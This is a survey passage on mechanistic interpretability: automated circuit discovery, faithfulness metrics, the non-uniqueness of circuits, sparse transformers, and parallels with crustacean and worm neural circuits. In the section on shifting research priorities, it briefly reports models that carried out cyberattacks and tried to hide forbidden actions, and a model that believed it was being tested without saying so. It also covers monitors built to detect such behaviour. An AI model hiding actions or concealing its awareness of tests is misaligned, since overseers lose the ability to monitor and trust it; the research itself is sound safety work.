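Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define circuits as the minimal subgraphs of a network that are responsible for a given task. Researchers at first found them by hand, testing one component after another. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this work into an algorithm, called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and layers of neurons, and works as follows:

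1. Choose prompts that show the behaviour, and for each one a corrupted version that removes the information the behaviour depends on.
2. Start at the output and move backwards through the graph, so that each node comes before the nodes that feed into it.
3. For each link into the current node, replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
4. Measure how much further this moves the output probabilities from those of the full model. If the increase is below a threshold, delete the link for good. Otherwise restore it.
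5. When a node has no links left to the output, drop it.

One test of ACDC used a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 links, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. This was good evidence that a program could find such links, although the test compared ACDC with human judgement, not with a known correct answer.

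ACDC tests links one at a time, so the order can matter. Suppose two links carry the same signal and either is enough to produce the answer. When ACDC tests the first, the output doesn't change, so it deletes the link. When it tests the second, the model can no longer produce the answer without it, so ACDC keeps it. In the opposite order, it would keep the other link. Either resulting circuit works, but neither shows that the intact model uses both links. Small losses can also accumulate. With a threshold of 0.01, deleting 1,000 links could in principle move the output by nearly 10 units, even though each deletion moved it by less than 0.01.

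ACDC has to run the model at least once for every link, which is slow for large models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effects of all the links at once from gradients:

estimated effect = (corrupted value − normal value) × gradient.

The gradient is the rate at which the output score changes as the value on the link changes. Computing the formula for all the links takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many links there are. The program then keeps the links with the largest estimated effects.

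The estimate treats the model as linear, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a link carries 8 on the normal prompt and 12 on the corrupted one, and feeds a neuron that computes max(0, a − 10). At 8 the neuron is off and the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but the real effect is 2. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) average the gradient over several points between the two values. Here the gradient is 0 for half of the way and 1 for the other half, so the estimate is 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is correct. They found that circuits chosen this way reproduced the model's behaviour better than those chosen with the simpler formula, even though the latter also overlapped heavily with circuits from earlier work, so missing a few links can make a large difference.

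### Scoring a circuit

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit, run alone, reproduces the behaviour of the full network. A common version is

faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score),

where the corrupted score is what remains when every component has its corrupted value. If the full model scores 3.5, the corrupted model 0.5 and the circuit 3.2, faithfulness is 2.7/3, or 90%. It can exceed 100% if the circuit leaves out components that oppose the right answer.

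An average can hide large errors. If the full model scores 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 1 and 5, the circuit is 100% faithful on average but off by 2 on each prompt. The faithfulness score also depends on what replaces the deleted parts, as the result of a single ablation does. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that seemingly minor choices of this kind changed the scores of published circuits considerably. A figure such as "90% faithful" therefore means little without a description of the ablation.

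Minimality requires that a circuit contain nothing unnecessary. A simple test is to remove each component in turn and check that the score falls, but this would reject genuine backups. Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit for the task with two names, used a more careful definition. For each component, there must be some set of other components such that removing the component after that set changes the score substantially.

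A circuit can pass this test and still not be the smallest one that works. Pruning that removes one part at a time stops when no remaining part can be removed, but a different series of deletions might have led to a smaller circuit, or to one of the same size with different parts. Similarly, each of Cotterell and Sharpe's six mechanisms had its own core.

### Eighty-five circuits for one function

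In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations can satisfy the field's criteria, using networks small enough to examine every circuit. Their main example, trained to compute XOR, has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They ran each possible subnetwork alone, with everything else deleted, and found that 85 gave the right answer every time.

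For each of the 85 circuits, they looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates. An interpretation is consistent if every neuron's activity, sorted into "0" and "1", matches what its gate should output given the gates before it. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

So many can arise because the logic gate a neuron implements can depend on which of its values we count as "1". For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has a value of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count any value above 0.5 as "1", and an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5. Two such options for each of six neurons would give up to 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and three options would give up to 3⁶ = 729, though not all of them would fit together.

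Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, as some researchers do, by choosing an algorithm first and then searching for neurons that might carry out its steps. To test a match, researchers change an intermediate value in the algorithm to the value it would have for another input, make the corresponding change in the network, and check that both give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR, and both matched the network perfectly, with 159 ways in total to assign their steps to groups of neurons.

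As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team searched for circuits first, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons. The circuit-first counts are underestimates because the team examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

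Adding a harmless neuron to a working circuit makes another working circuit, so many of the 85 circuits probably contain one another and are not competing explanations. The ambiguity between AND and OR exists partly because Méloux and colleagues allowed only two values per neuron. "This neuron counts the active inputs" would be a better description than either. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so getting all the answers right is a weak requirement.

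But the main result holds despite these objections. Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the sparsest circuit, but report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question rejecting an entirely different explanation only because it has one more node. The two algorithms passed a test based on interventions, which is stricter than checking that outputs match.

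It is less clear whether the problem is as serious in larger models. When the researchers trained a network of fixed size to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model performs a vast number of tasks, which might reduce the number further, but it also has far more components, and size had the larger effect in these experiments. The researchers also tested one bigger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Each still works when attached to the complete first half of the network, so the whole network has at least as many.

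Two different circuits that each perform the same task have been compared to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different entities but predict the same results. Physicists accept both. The comparison holds only partly, because circuits that use different neurons make some different predictions. If only the first circuit is active in the intact network, disabling its neurons should destroy the behaviour, and disabling neurons found only in the second should have no effect. If both are active, disabling them together should reveal it. Researchers can test these predictions, but only on the full network, because each circuit works when run alone.

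An engineer who wants to predict or change what a model does may not need a unique explanation, because any circuit that allows this is good enough. Méloux and colleagues cite as an example the argument over misleading patches, in which defenders of the method replied in part that it still predicted and controlled the model. This standard is reasonable for situations like those tested. The mechanism matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether the model will behave the same way in a new situation, because mechanisms that agree on the tested prompts can differ elsewhere.

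### Do found circuits stay the same?

A program that finds one circuit out of many might find a different one on a second run. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) by running the averaged-gradient method repeatedly while they resampled the prompts, paraphrased them, changed the method's settings or added noise to the intervention. The circuits varied considerably in structure and were sensitive to the settings.

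Some variation is harmless, because it may not matter which of two components the program picks if they do nearly the same thing. But a published diagram usually shows a single circuit and doesn't indicate which links would appear again with another sample of prompts. A simple improvement is to repeat the search on many random samples and report how often each link appears. This would show how stable the result is, although a method can make the same mistake every time.

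*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, makes the broader case. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found brain areas whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Several interpretability methods, including some based on interventions, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

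One baseline for a pruned circuit is a random circuit of the same size. Another, as for motif counts, is the result of running the same search on an untrained copy of the model, since a large enough network may contain a subnetwork that produces almost any simple behaviour even before training.

### Training networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which most weights were zero, rather than pruning a dense network after training. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few places, which made it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

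They still had to prune these models to find the part that does a particular job. For each of 20 simple tasks, mostly about completing Python code, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could reach a fixed level of performance with every other node held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with the same overall quality of prediction. When the team removed only the circuit, the model failed the task. The circuits were thus both sufficient and necessary, which rules out the possibility that pruning had found a circuit that works alone but that the full model doesn't use.

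One circuit closes a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. A neuron in the first layer responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The circuit uses five channels of the residual stream, two neurons and one attention head, and a person can follow every step.

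A second circuit determines how many brackets the model closes at the end of a nested list. It in effect averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. This successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a faithfulness score, because it concerned inputs outside the set used to find the circuit.

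Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they had difficulty keeping larger ones interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Reducing the bacterium to a minimal genome also slowed its growth to a third of the normal speed. In both cases, the researchers studied a system built to be simple. The circuit for quotation marks explains how the sparse model handles them, but a dense model may do the same job differently. Gao's team reports early attempts to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one.

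Some researchers now argue that ordinary models are already sparse enough. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, from the company Goodfire, find that individual neurons in language models are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation". In one of their results, as summarised in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that few neurons matter much at any one moment. It doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons could be deleted, because the weakest activations presumably belong to different neurons on different text. An average over ordinary text can also hide serious damage to rare abilities.

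In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata disputes the account of superposition that he and his colleagues once drew from InceptionV1. He now attributes the confusing neurons in its last layers mainly to flaws in the architecture and weak tools. In a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with later architectural improvements, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could prune a model's own neurons without first training a second network to extract features, which would remove one source of variation in the result. They would still have to show which of the remaining circuits the model uses.

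### Moving away from complete explanations

Two of the largest interpretability teams have given up complete mechanistic explanation as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress directly. Conmy, who led the work on ACDC, is a co-author.

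Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritizes research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of how models think at other levels of description. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and other work was more urgent. Models had misbehaved in ways that needed investigation, including carrying out cyberattacks on real systems and trying to hide forbidden actions. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less.

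This is a decision about priorities and doesn't prove that a complete explanation is impossible. Biologists can't explain nearly a third of the genes in the minimal genome, yet they can grow the cell, alter it and predict much of what it does. Similarly, an investigator who wants to know why a model hid an action may need only one fact about the model's internal state, rather than every step that led to it.

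Lindsey reports more success with translating a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which one language model describes an activation vector in words and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

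The method avoids the search for a circuit but has a similar weakness. A description scores well if the vector can be rebuilt from it, and the training does not directly require the description to be true. The two models could in principle learn wording that encodes the vector but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed as the description implied.

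## Comparison across individuals, species and training runs

Wang and colleagues found a circuit for choosing between two names in a single set of weights, those of GPT-2 small. If OpenAI had trained the same network again from different random starting weights, the network might have learned a different circuit. Biologists have the same problem when they work out a circuit in one animal and want to draw conclusions about the species.

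Whether a circuit found in one brain or network also holds for another depends on what has to match. Two systems agree in behaviour if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They agree in algorithm if they also go through the same intermediate steps, and in wiring if corresponding parts carry out those steps through similar connections. For example, two children who answer 42 to 6 × 7 agree in behaviour, but one may have memorised the table while the other adds up six sevens. If both add sevens, they share an algorithm but probably use different neurons.

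Agreement in behaviour is the easiest to test and implies the least about the other two levels. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* cites work in which rats did about equally well on a decision task using different strategies, and reports similar diversity among artificial networks trained on decisions that combine several senses.

### The stomach rhythm of lobsters and crabs

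The best-studied case in biology is a small cluster of neurons that moves the stomach of lobsters and crabs. In its three-phase pyloric rhythm, a group of pacemaker neurons fires a burst, followed by a neuron called LP and then a group of neurons called PY. The pacemakers inhibit LP and PY, which fire on the rebound when the inhibition ends. LP recovers faster, so it fires first.

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated how precisely an animal must set its connection strengths to produce this rhythm. They simplified the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance). At 100 nanosiemens, a synapse almost completely controls the receiving neuron's voltage. They also used five versions of the pacemaker,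 five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their ion channels, the pores that carry current across a cell's membrane. They simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits.

About four million circuits (20%) fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then kept only those in which 15 features of timing were all within two standard deviations of the average recorded from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the total), which included all 150 combinations of model neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength in the range, including zero, but the synapse from LP to PY, which is also weak in real animals, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits.

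In an even stricter test, Prinz and colleagues chose three successful circuits, one each with a fast, medium and slow rhythm, and looked for others that matched each one to within 10% on all 15 features. Each had between 207 and 633 matches, and most of the synapses still varied over the whole range.

The simulations show that circuits can behave very similarly even when their wiring differs greatly. But nearly 98% of the combinations failed the lobster test, so the strengths aren't arbitrary. A synapse can have almost any strength, but only if the rest of the circuit suits it. The simulated circuits had to work under only one set of conditions, whereas Prinz and colleagues note that real circuits have to work under many chemical influences, which might rule out some of the solutions.

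Models can show which circuit parameters are possible, but animals might use only a small part of that range, and only measurements can show how much they vary. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues critically examined the conclusion that real circuits are built with widely varying parameters. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* also found wide parameter variation in a different kind of model. In a set of artificially evolved circuits with closely matched pyloric timing, seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

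Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009) measured the timing of neurons' bursts in 69 crabs in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*. The length of a cycle ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds, but each neuron's burst started and ended at nearly the same fraction of the cycle in every crab, with a standard deviation of at most 0.05 of a cycle.

In 22 crabs they also measured two inhibitory inputs to LP, from different pacemaker neurons. One averaged 97 nanosiemens (standard deviation 32) and the other 57 (standard deviation 23). If the two varied independently, their total would have a standard deviation of √(32² + 23²), or about 39. The measured value was 29, because the stronger one input was, the weaker the other tended to be (a correlation of −0.46). The inputs therefore partly compensate for each other, but not completely, since the strength of the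 second input had a correlation of 0.77 with the point in the cycle at which LP began to fire.

A later review, *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023), reports that any one parameter varies twofold to sixfold across animals. That is far more variation than one would expect if animals had to tune each parameter precisely, but much less than the simulations allowed.

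Individuals can behave differently without differing in every kind of parameter. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* describes a model of motor neurons in leeches. With synapse strengths close to those measured in each animal, one set of ion-channel properties reproduced the individual timing of all six leeches. This shows that differences in the synapses are enough to explain the differences in timing. Real leeches may still differ in their neurons, because other sets of properties worked too.

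### Heat reveals hidden differences

Crabs live in water whose temperature changes, and heat affects each type of ion channel differently. Marder reports that the pyloric rhythm speeds up as the temperature rises from 7°C to 23°C but keeps its three phases in nearly all crabs. At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down differently in each animal, although all the crabs look normal at 11°C, the usual laboratory temperature.

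*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* argues that many different circuits must produce the same output, because a circuit has many more parameters than its output has independent features. Disturbing these circuits can help tell them apart. For example, injecting current into one neuron shifts the timing of the others by an amount that depends on the connections between them.

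### Averages that describe no individual

If individuals reach the same behaviour in different ways, a model built from their average parameters may not reproduce it. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, demonstrated this with a model of a single neuron. They gave 2,000 copies random densities of five types of ion channel and found 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. A model neuron with the average densities of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

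A neuron needs a large potassium current to reset it after its first spike and a large sodium current to start a second, so it fires only once if either current is small. Suppose "small" means less than 3 units. A neuron with 1 unit of sodium current and 9 of potassium fires once, and so does a neuron with 9 and 1. A neuron with the average of their currents, 5 units of each, can fire twice. Measuring sodium in some animals and potassium in others would hide the problem, because the measurements would show only that each current tends to be small.

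Averaging sometimes works, as it did in the same model for the neurons that fired two or more spikes. But it can produce a circuit that no individual has, and the remedy is to measure several parameters in the same animal.

Averaging two trained networks can fail even when they share an algorithm. Suppose each network copies two inputs, x₁ and x₂, to two outputs through two hidden units. In one network, the first hidden unit carries x₁ and the second carries x₂. In the other, the hidden units have swapped roles. If we average their weights, both hidden units and both outputs carry (x₁ + x₂)/2, so the difference between the inputs is lost. Researchers who compare the wiring of two training runs therefore have to match up the units first. Worm biologists can skip this step, because each neuron in *C. elegans* has a name and a recognisable position.

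### What the worm's map left out

Prinz's circuits show that many sets of connection strengths can produce the same behaviour. A single wiring diagram can also support many behaviours. In *From the connectome to brain function*, Bargmann and Marder (2013) give this as the main reason for the limited success of the *C. elegans* map. By 2013 researchers had found a function for over 60% of the worm's neuron types, mostly by killing neurons and watching the animal, but they still didn't know what most of the connections did.

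The worm's escape from touch depends on connections with few synapses. The touch neurons in the tail make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons, but only one class is essential for the escape. The touch neurons reach it through two chemical synapses and two gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between cells. In the head, the key link consists of two gap junctions out of 58 synapses. A researcher who looked for the most important connections by counting synapses would have picked the wrong ones, and Bargmann and Marder report that early guesses about the flow of information were largely incorrect.

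A circuit's behaviour can't be predicted from its wiring diagram alone, for several reasons. One neuron can drive opposite behaviours through different connections. The chemical synapses of the sensory neuron ADL make worms avoid a chemical that other worms release, but its gap junctions promote gathering. Signalling molecules that spread beyond the synapse can strengthen some connections and silence others, and they are invisible in the micrographs used to map the wiring. Neurons also differ in their ion channels. In one experiment, researchers used a computer to connect two crab neurons so that they inhibited each other and fired in turn. Changing either the strength of the connection or one current in a neuron's membrane greatly changed the rhythm, although the wiring diagram stayed the same.

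Later work measured how much the map leaves out. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording from the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals did not spread as models based on anatomy predicted, and experiments on mutants showed that signalling outside the synapses accounted for part of the difference. Randi and colleagues conclude that such signals affect neural activity even on short timescales. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of one large class of these signals, which form a densely connected network.

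The wiring diagram still helps biologists choose what to test, as it did for the touch circuit. In Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, Bargmann rejects the claim that biologists know nothing about how the worm's brain works and says, "Every time we do an experiment, we look at those wiring diagrams."

### Several worms and two flies

The original worm map combined pieces from a few animals, so it couldn't show how much individuals differ. *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2021) mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms of different ages, from hatching to adulthood. About 43% of the connections between cells were not consistently present from worm to worm. These variable connections were weak, averaging 1.4 synapses each in adults, compared with 6.6 for the stable ones, so they contained only 16%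 of all synapses.

The wiring of two worms therefore matches much better if we ignore weak connections. This supports the early motif studies' choice to count only pairs of worm neurons joined by at least five synapses, which left out most of the variable connections. But as worms grew, a rising share of their synapses ran from the sensory side of the brain towards the motor side, and the number of distinguishable modules rose from two to six. A motif count or modularity score for an adult may therefore not apply to a young worm. Only two of the eight worms were adults, so the study is better evidence of change with age than of differences between adults.

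*Inter-individual stereotypy of the Platynereis larval visual connectome* also found similar wiring in the visual circuits of two larvae of a marine worm. The connections between groups of cells had a correlation of 0.62 between the larvae, and both larvae had all the major connections.

A larger test came in October 2024, when the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of one adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Schlegel and colleagues (2024) compared it with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. Connections of more than ten synapses in one fly were very likely to exist in the other. However, the team could not reliably identify in the new map about a third of the cell types that researchers had proposed from the earlier one. Those researchers had divided one brain's neurons into too many types, which could be discovered only by comparing it with a second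 brain.

Shiu and colleagues (2024) also used the fly's wiring to predict function. They simulated the whole brain with simple model neurons with the same electrical properties. They took the connections from the map and inferred from each neuron's chemical transmitter whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. By activating the taste neurons for sugar in the simulation, they predicted which other neurons would respond and which could trigger feeding. Experiments on living flies confirmed many of the predictions.

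Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) fixed the wiring in a model of the fly's visual system and trained the unknown properties of its neurons so that the network could detect motion. The model's neurons agreed well with recordings of real ones from many earlier studies, although training from different starting points did not always give the same solution.

Both successful models used more than a list of connections. Shiu's model included the sign of each connection and covered a fairly direct route from taste to movement. Lappalainen's used a known task to narrow down the unknown properties. The worm's touch reflex also has a direct route, but it relies on gap junctions, which are hard to see in micrographs, and the original map lacked most of the connections' signs. The fly models also leave out much of the signalling beyond synapses, so their success may not extend to behaviours that depend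 on an animal's internal state.

### Universality in trained networks

The third claim in *Zoom In*, called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different models. Its best examples were curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, both of which appeared in four image classifiers with different designs. These examples show that the networks share features, which are the intermediate results of an algorithm, but two networks can both detect curves while computing them in different ways.

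Induction heads are the best evidence of universality in language models. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If "Mary Smith" appears early in a text and "Mary" appears again, the head attends to the token after the first "Mary" and makes "Smith" more likely. It usually depends on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came before. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found induction heads in transformers of very different sizes, provided they had at least two layers. The heads formed abruptly, early in training, as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

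Induction heads in different models mostly share an algorithm, but they are in different places, so the wiring differs. The algorithm may vary too, because researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, and two heads could pass that test through different internal steps. The link between induction heads and the wider ability to learn from context also changes during training. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites later findings that learning from context can be limited to an early stage of training, and that models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised it in their weights.

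In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) include shared representations among the universal phenomena they expect a future theory to explain. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their proposed theory to physics, and expect the theory to describe mainly coarse statistics of learning. Individual circuits could still differ under such a theory.

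### Two ways to add on a clock

The clearest evidence against a strong form of universality comes from small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks can learn at least two different algorithms for this task. Both start by placing each number a on a circle at an angle θ_a.

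The clock algorithm adds the two angles. A network can do this by multiplying coordinates, since

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b,

and a similar formula gives the sine. For 9 and 5, the angles are 270° and 150°. They add up to 420°, or 60° after a full turn, which is 2 o'clock.

The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead. Its horizontal coordinate is

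½(cos θ_a + cos θ_b) = cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) × cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2),

and the vertical one has the same form with a sine as the last factor. The midpoint of 9 and 5 is in the direction of 7 o'clock, and so is the midpoint of 8 and 6, which also add up to 2. The numbers 1 and 1 add up to 2 as well, but their midpoint is at 1 o'clock, directly opposite 7. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to learn that both ends of the line mean the same answer.

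The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock algorithm lacks. If the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, such as 10 and 4, their midpoint is the centre and gives no information about the sum. A network can get around this by using several circles on which the numbers appear in different orders. Researchers can also use the weakness to tell which algorithm a network uses, because a pizza network's scores for the right answer depend on how far apart the two numbers are, even if every answer is correct.

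Zhong and colleagues found that networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those with fixed attention weights tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Small changes to the settings or starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran several versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel. These networks give the same answers but compute them with different algorithms.

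How different the algorithms are depends on how we describe them. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a broader class of tasks that includes modular addition. They concluded that all their networks used circuits from one family, but that which circuits each network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. For modular addition, this means that networks may use different circles. McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further and argued that the clock and the pizza are both versions of one abstract algorithm, which combines several partial answers until only one candidate fits them all. This description is reasonable, but it omits the difference that makes only the pizza weak on opposite numbers. Researchers who claim universality therefore need to state which details they are ignoring.

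### Other seeds, sizes and training steps

Biderman and colleagues observe that most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single point in its training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 medium, in a model trained from another random seed, or earlier in the same model's training. The circuit for choosing between two names is a partial exception, because Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) reproduced it in a larger GPT-2 model.

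The studies that make such comparisons tend to find more agreement in behaviour and algorithm than in wiring. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) compared the behaviour of small language models across 50 training runs, ten seeds for each of five sizes, and found highly consistent learning apart from a few outliers. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and others that followed circuits through training and across model sizes. The high-level mechanisms were consistent, but the individual components involved fluctuated considerably. Biderman and colleagues also cite Rivière and Trott's 2025 finding that the heads most responsible for interpreting ambiguous words were in different layers in different seeds.

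Biderman and colleagues infer that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level for a scientific theory. They are right about a theory of language models in general, but someone who wants to monitor or repair one deployed model needs to know which components that model uses, just as a surgeon needs a scan of the patient as well as a textbook.

Even the algorithm can differ between seeds. Li and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models and found that certain attention patterns correlated with how a model behaved on unfamiliar inputs. As with the heated crabs, differences between the models appeared under conditions outside their normal range. The correlation suggests that researchers could sometimes predict these differences from a model's attention patterns, before testing it on such inputs.

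Comparing stages of training can also correct a mistaken view of what a part is for. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of object, so they looked promising for interpretability. Later work found that this selectivity harmed performance, and a 2023 study traced it to early training and described it as a vestige of that stage. Someone who examined only the finished network would have found neurons with a clear meaning and no sign that the network could do without their selectivity.

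Researchers can test a developmental explanation by changing the training. Chen and colleagues (2024) noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of sentence structure and later improve at grammar. They changed when the representation appeared and confirmed that it helped cause the improvement. This is stronger evidence than finding the same order of events in many seeds, since two abilities could always appear in the same order without one causing the other.

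The tools for finding features also add variation. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that auxiliary networks trained to extract features from the same model can learn different features if they start from different random weights. Two attribution graphs of the same model may therefore differ. Before researchers attribute a difference in features to a difference between models, they should train two auxiliary networks on one model from different random weights and measure how much their features differ.
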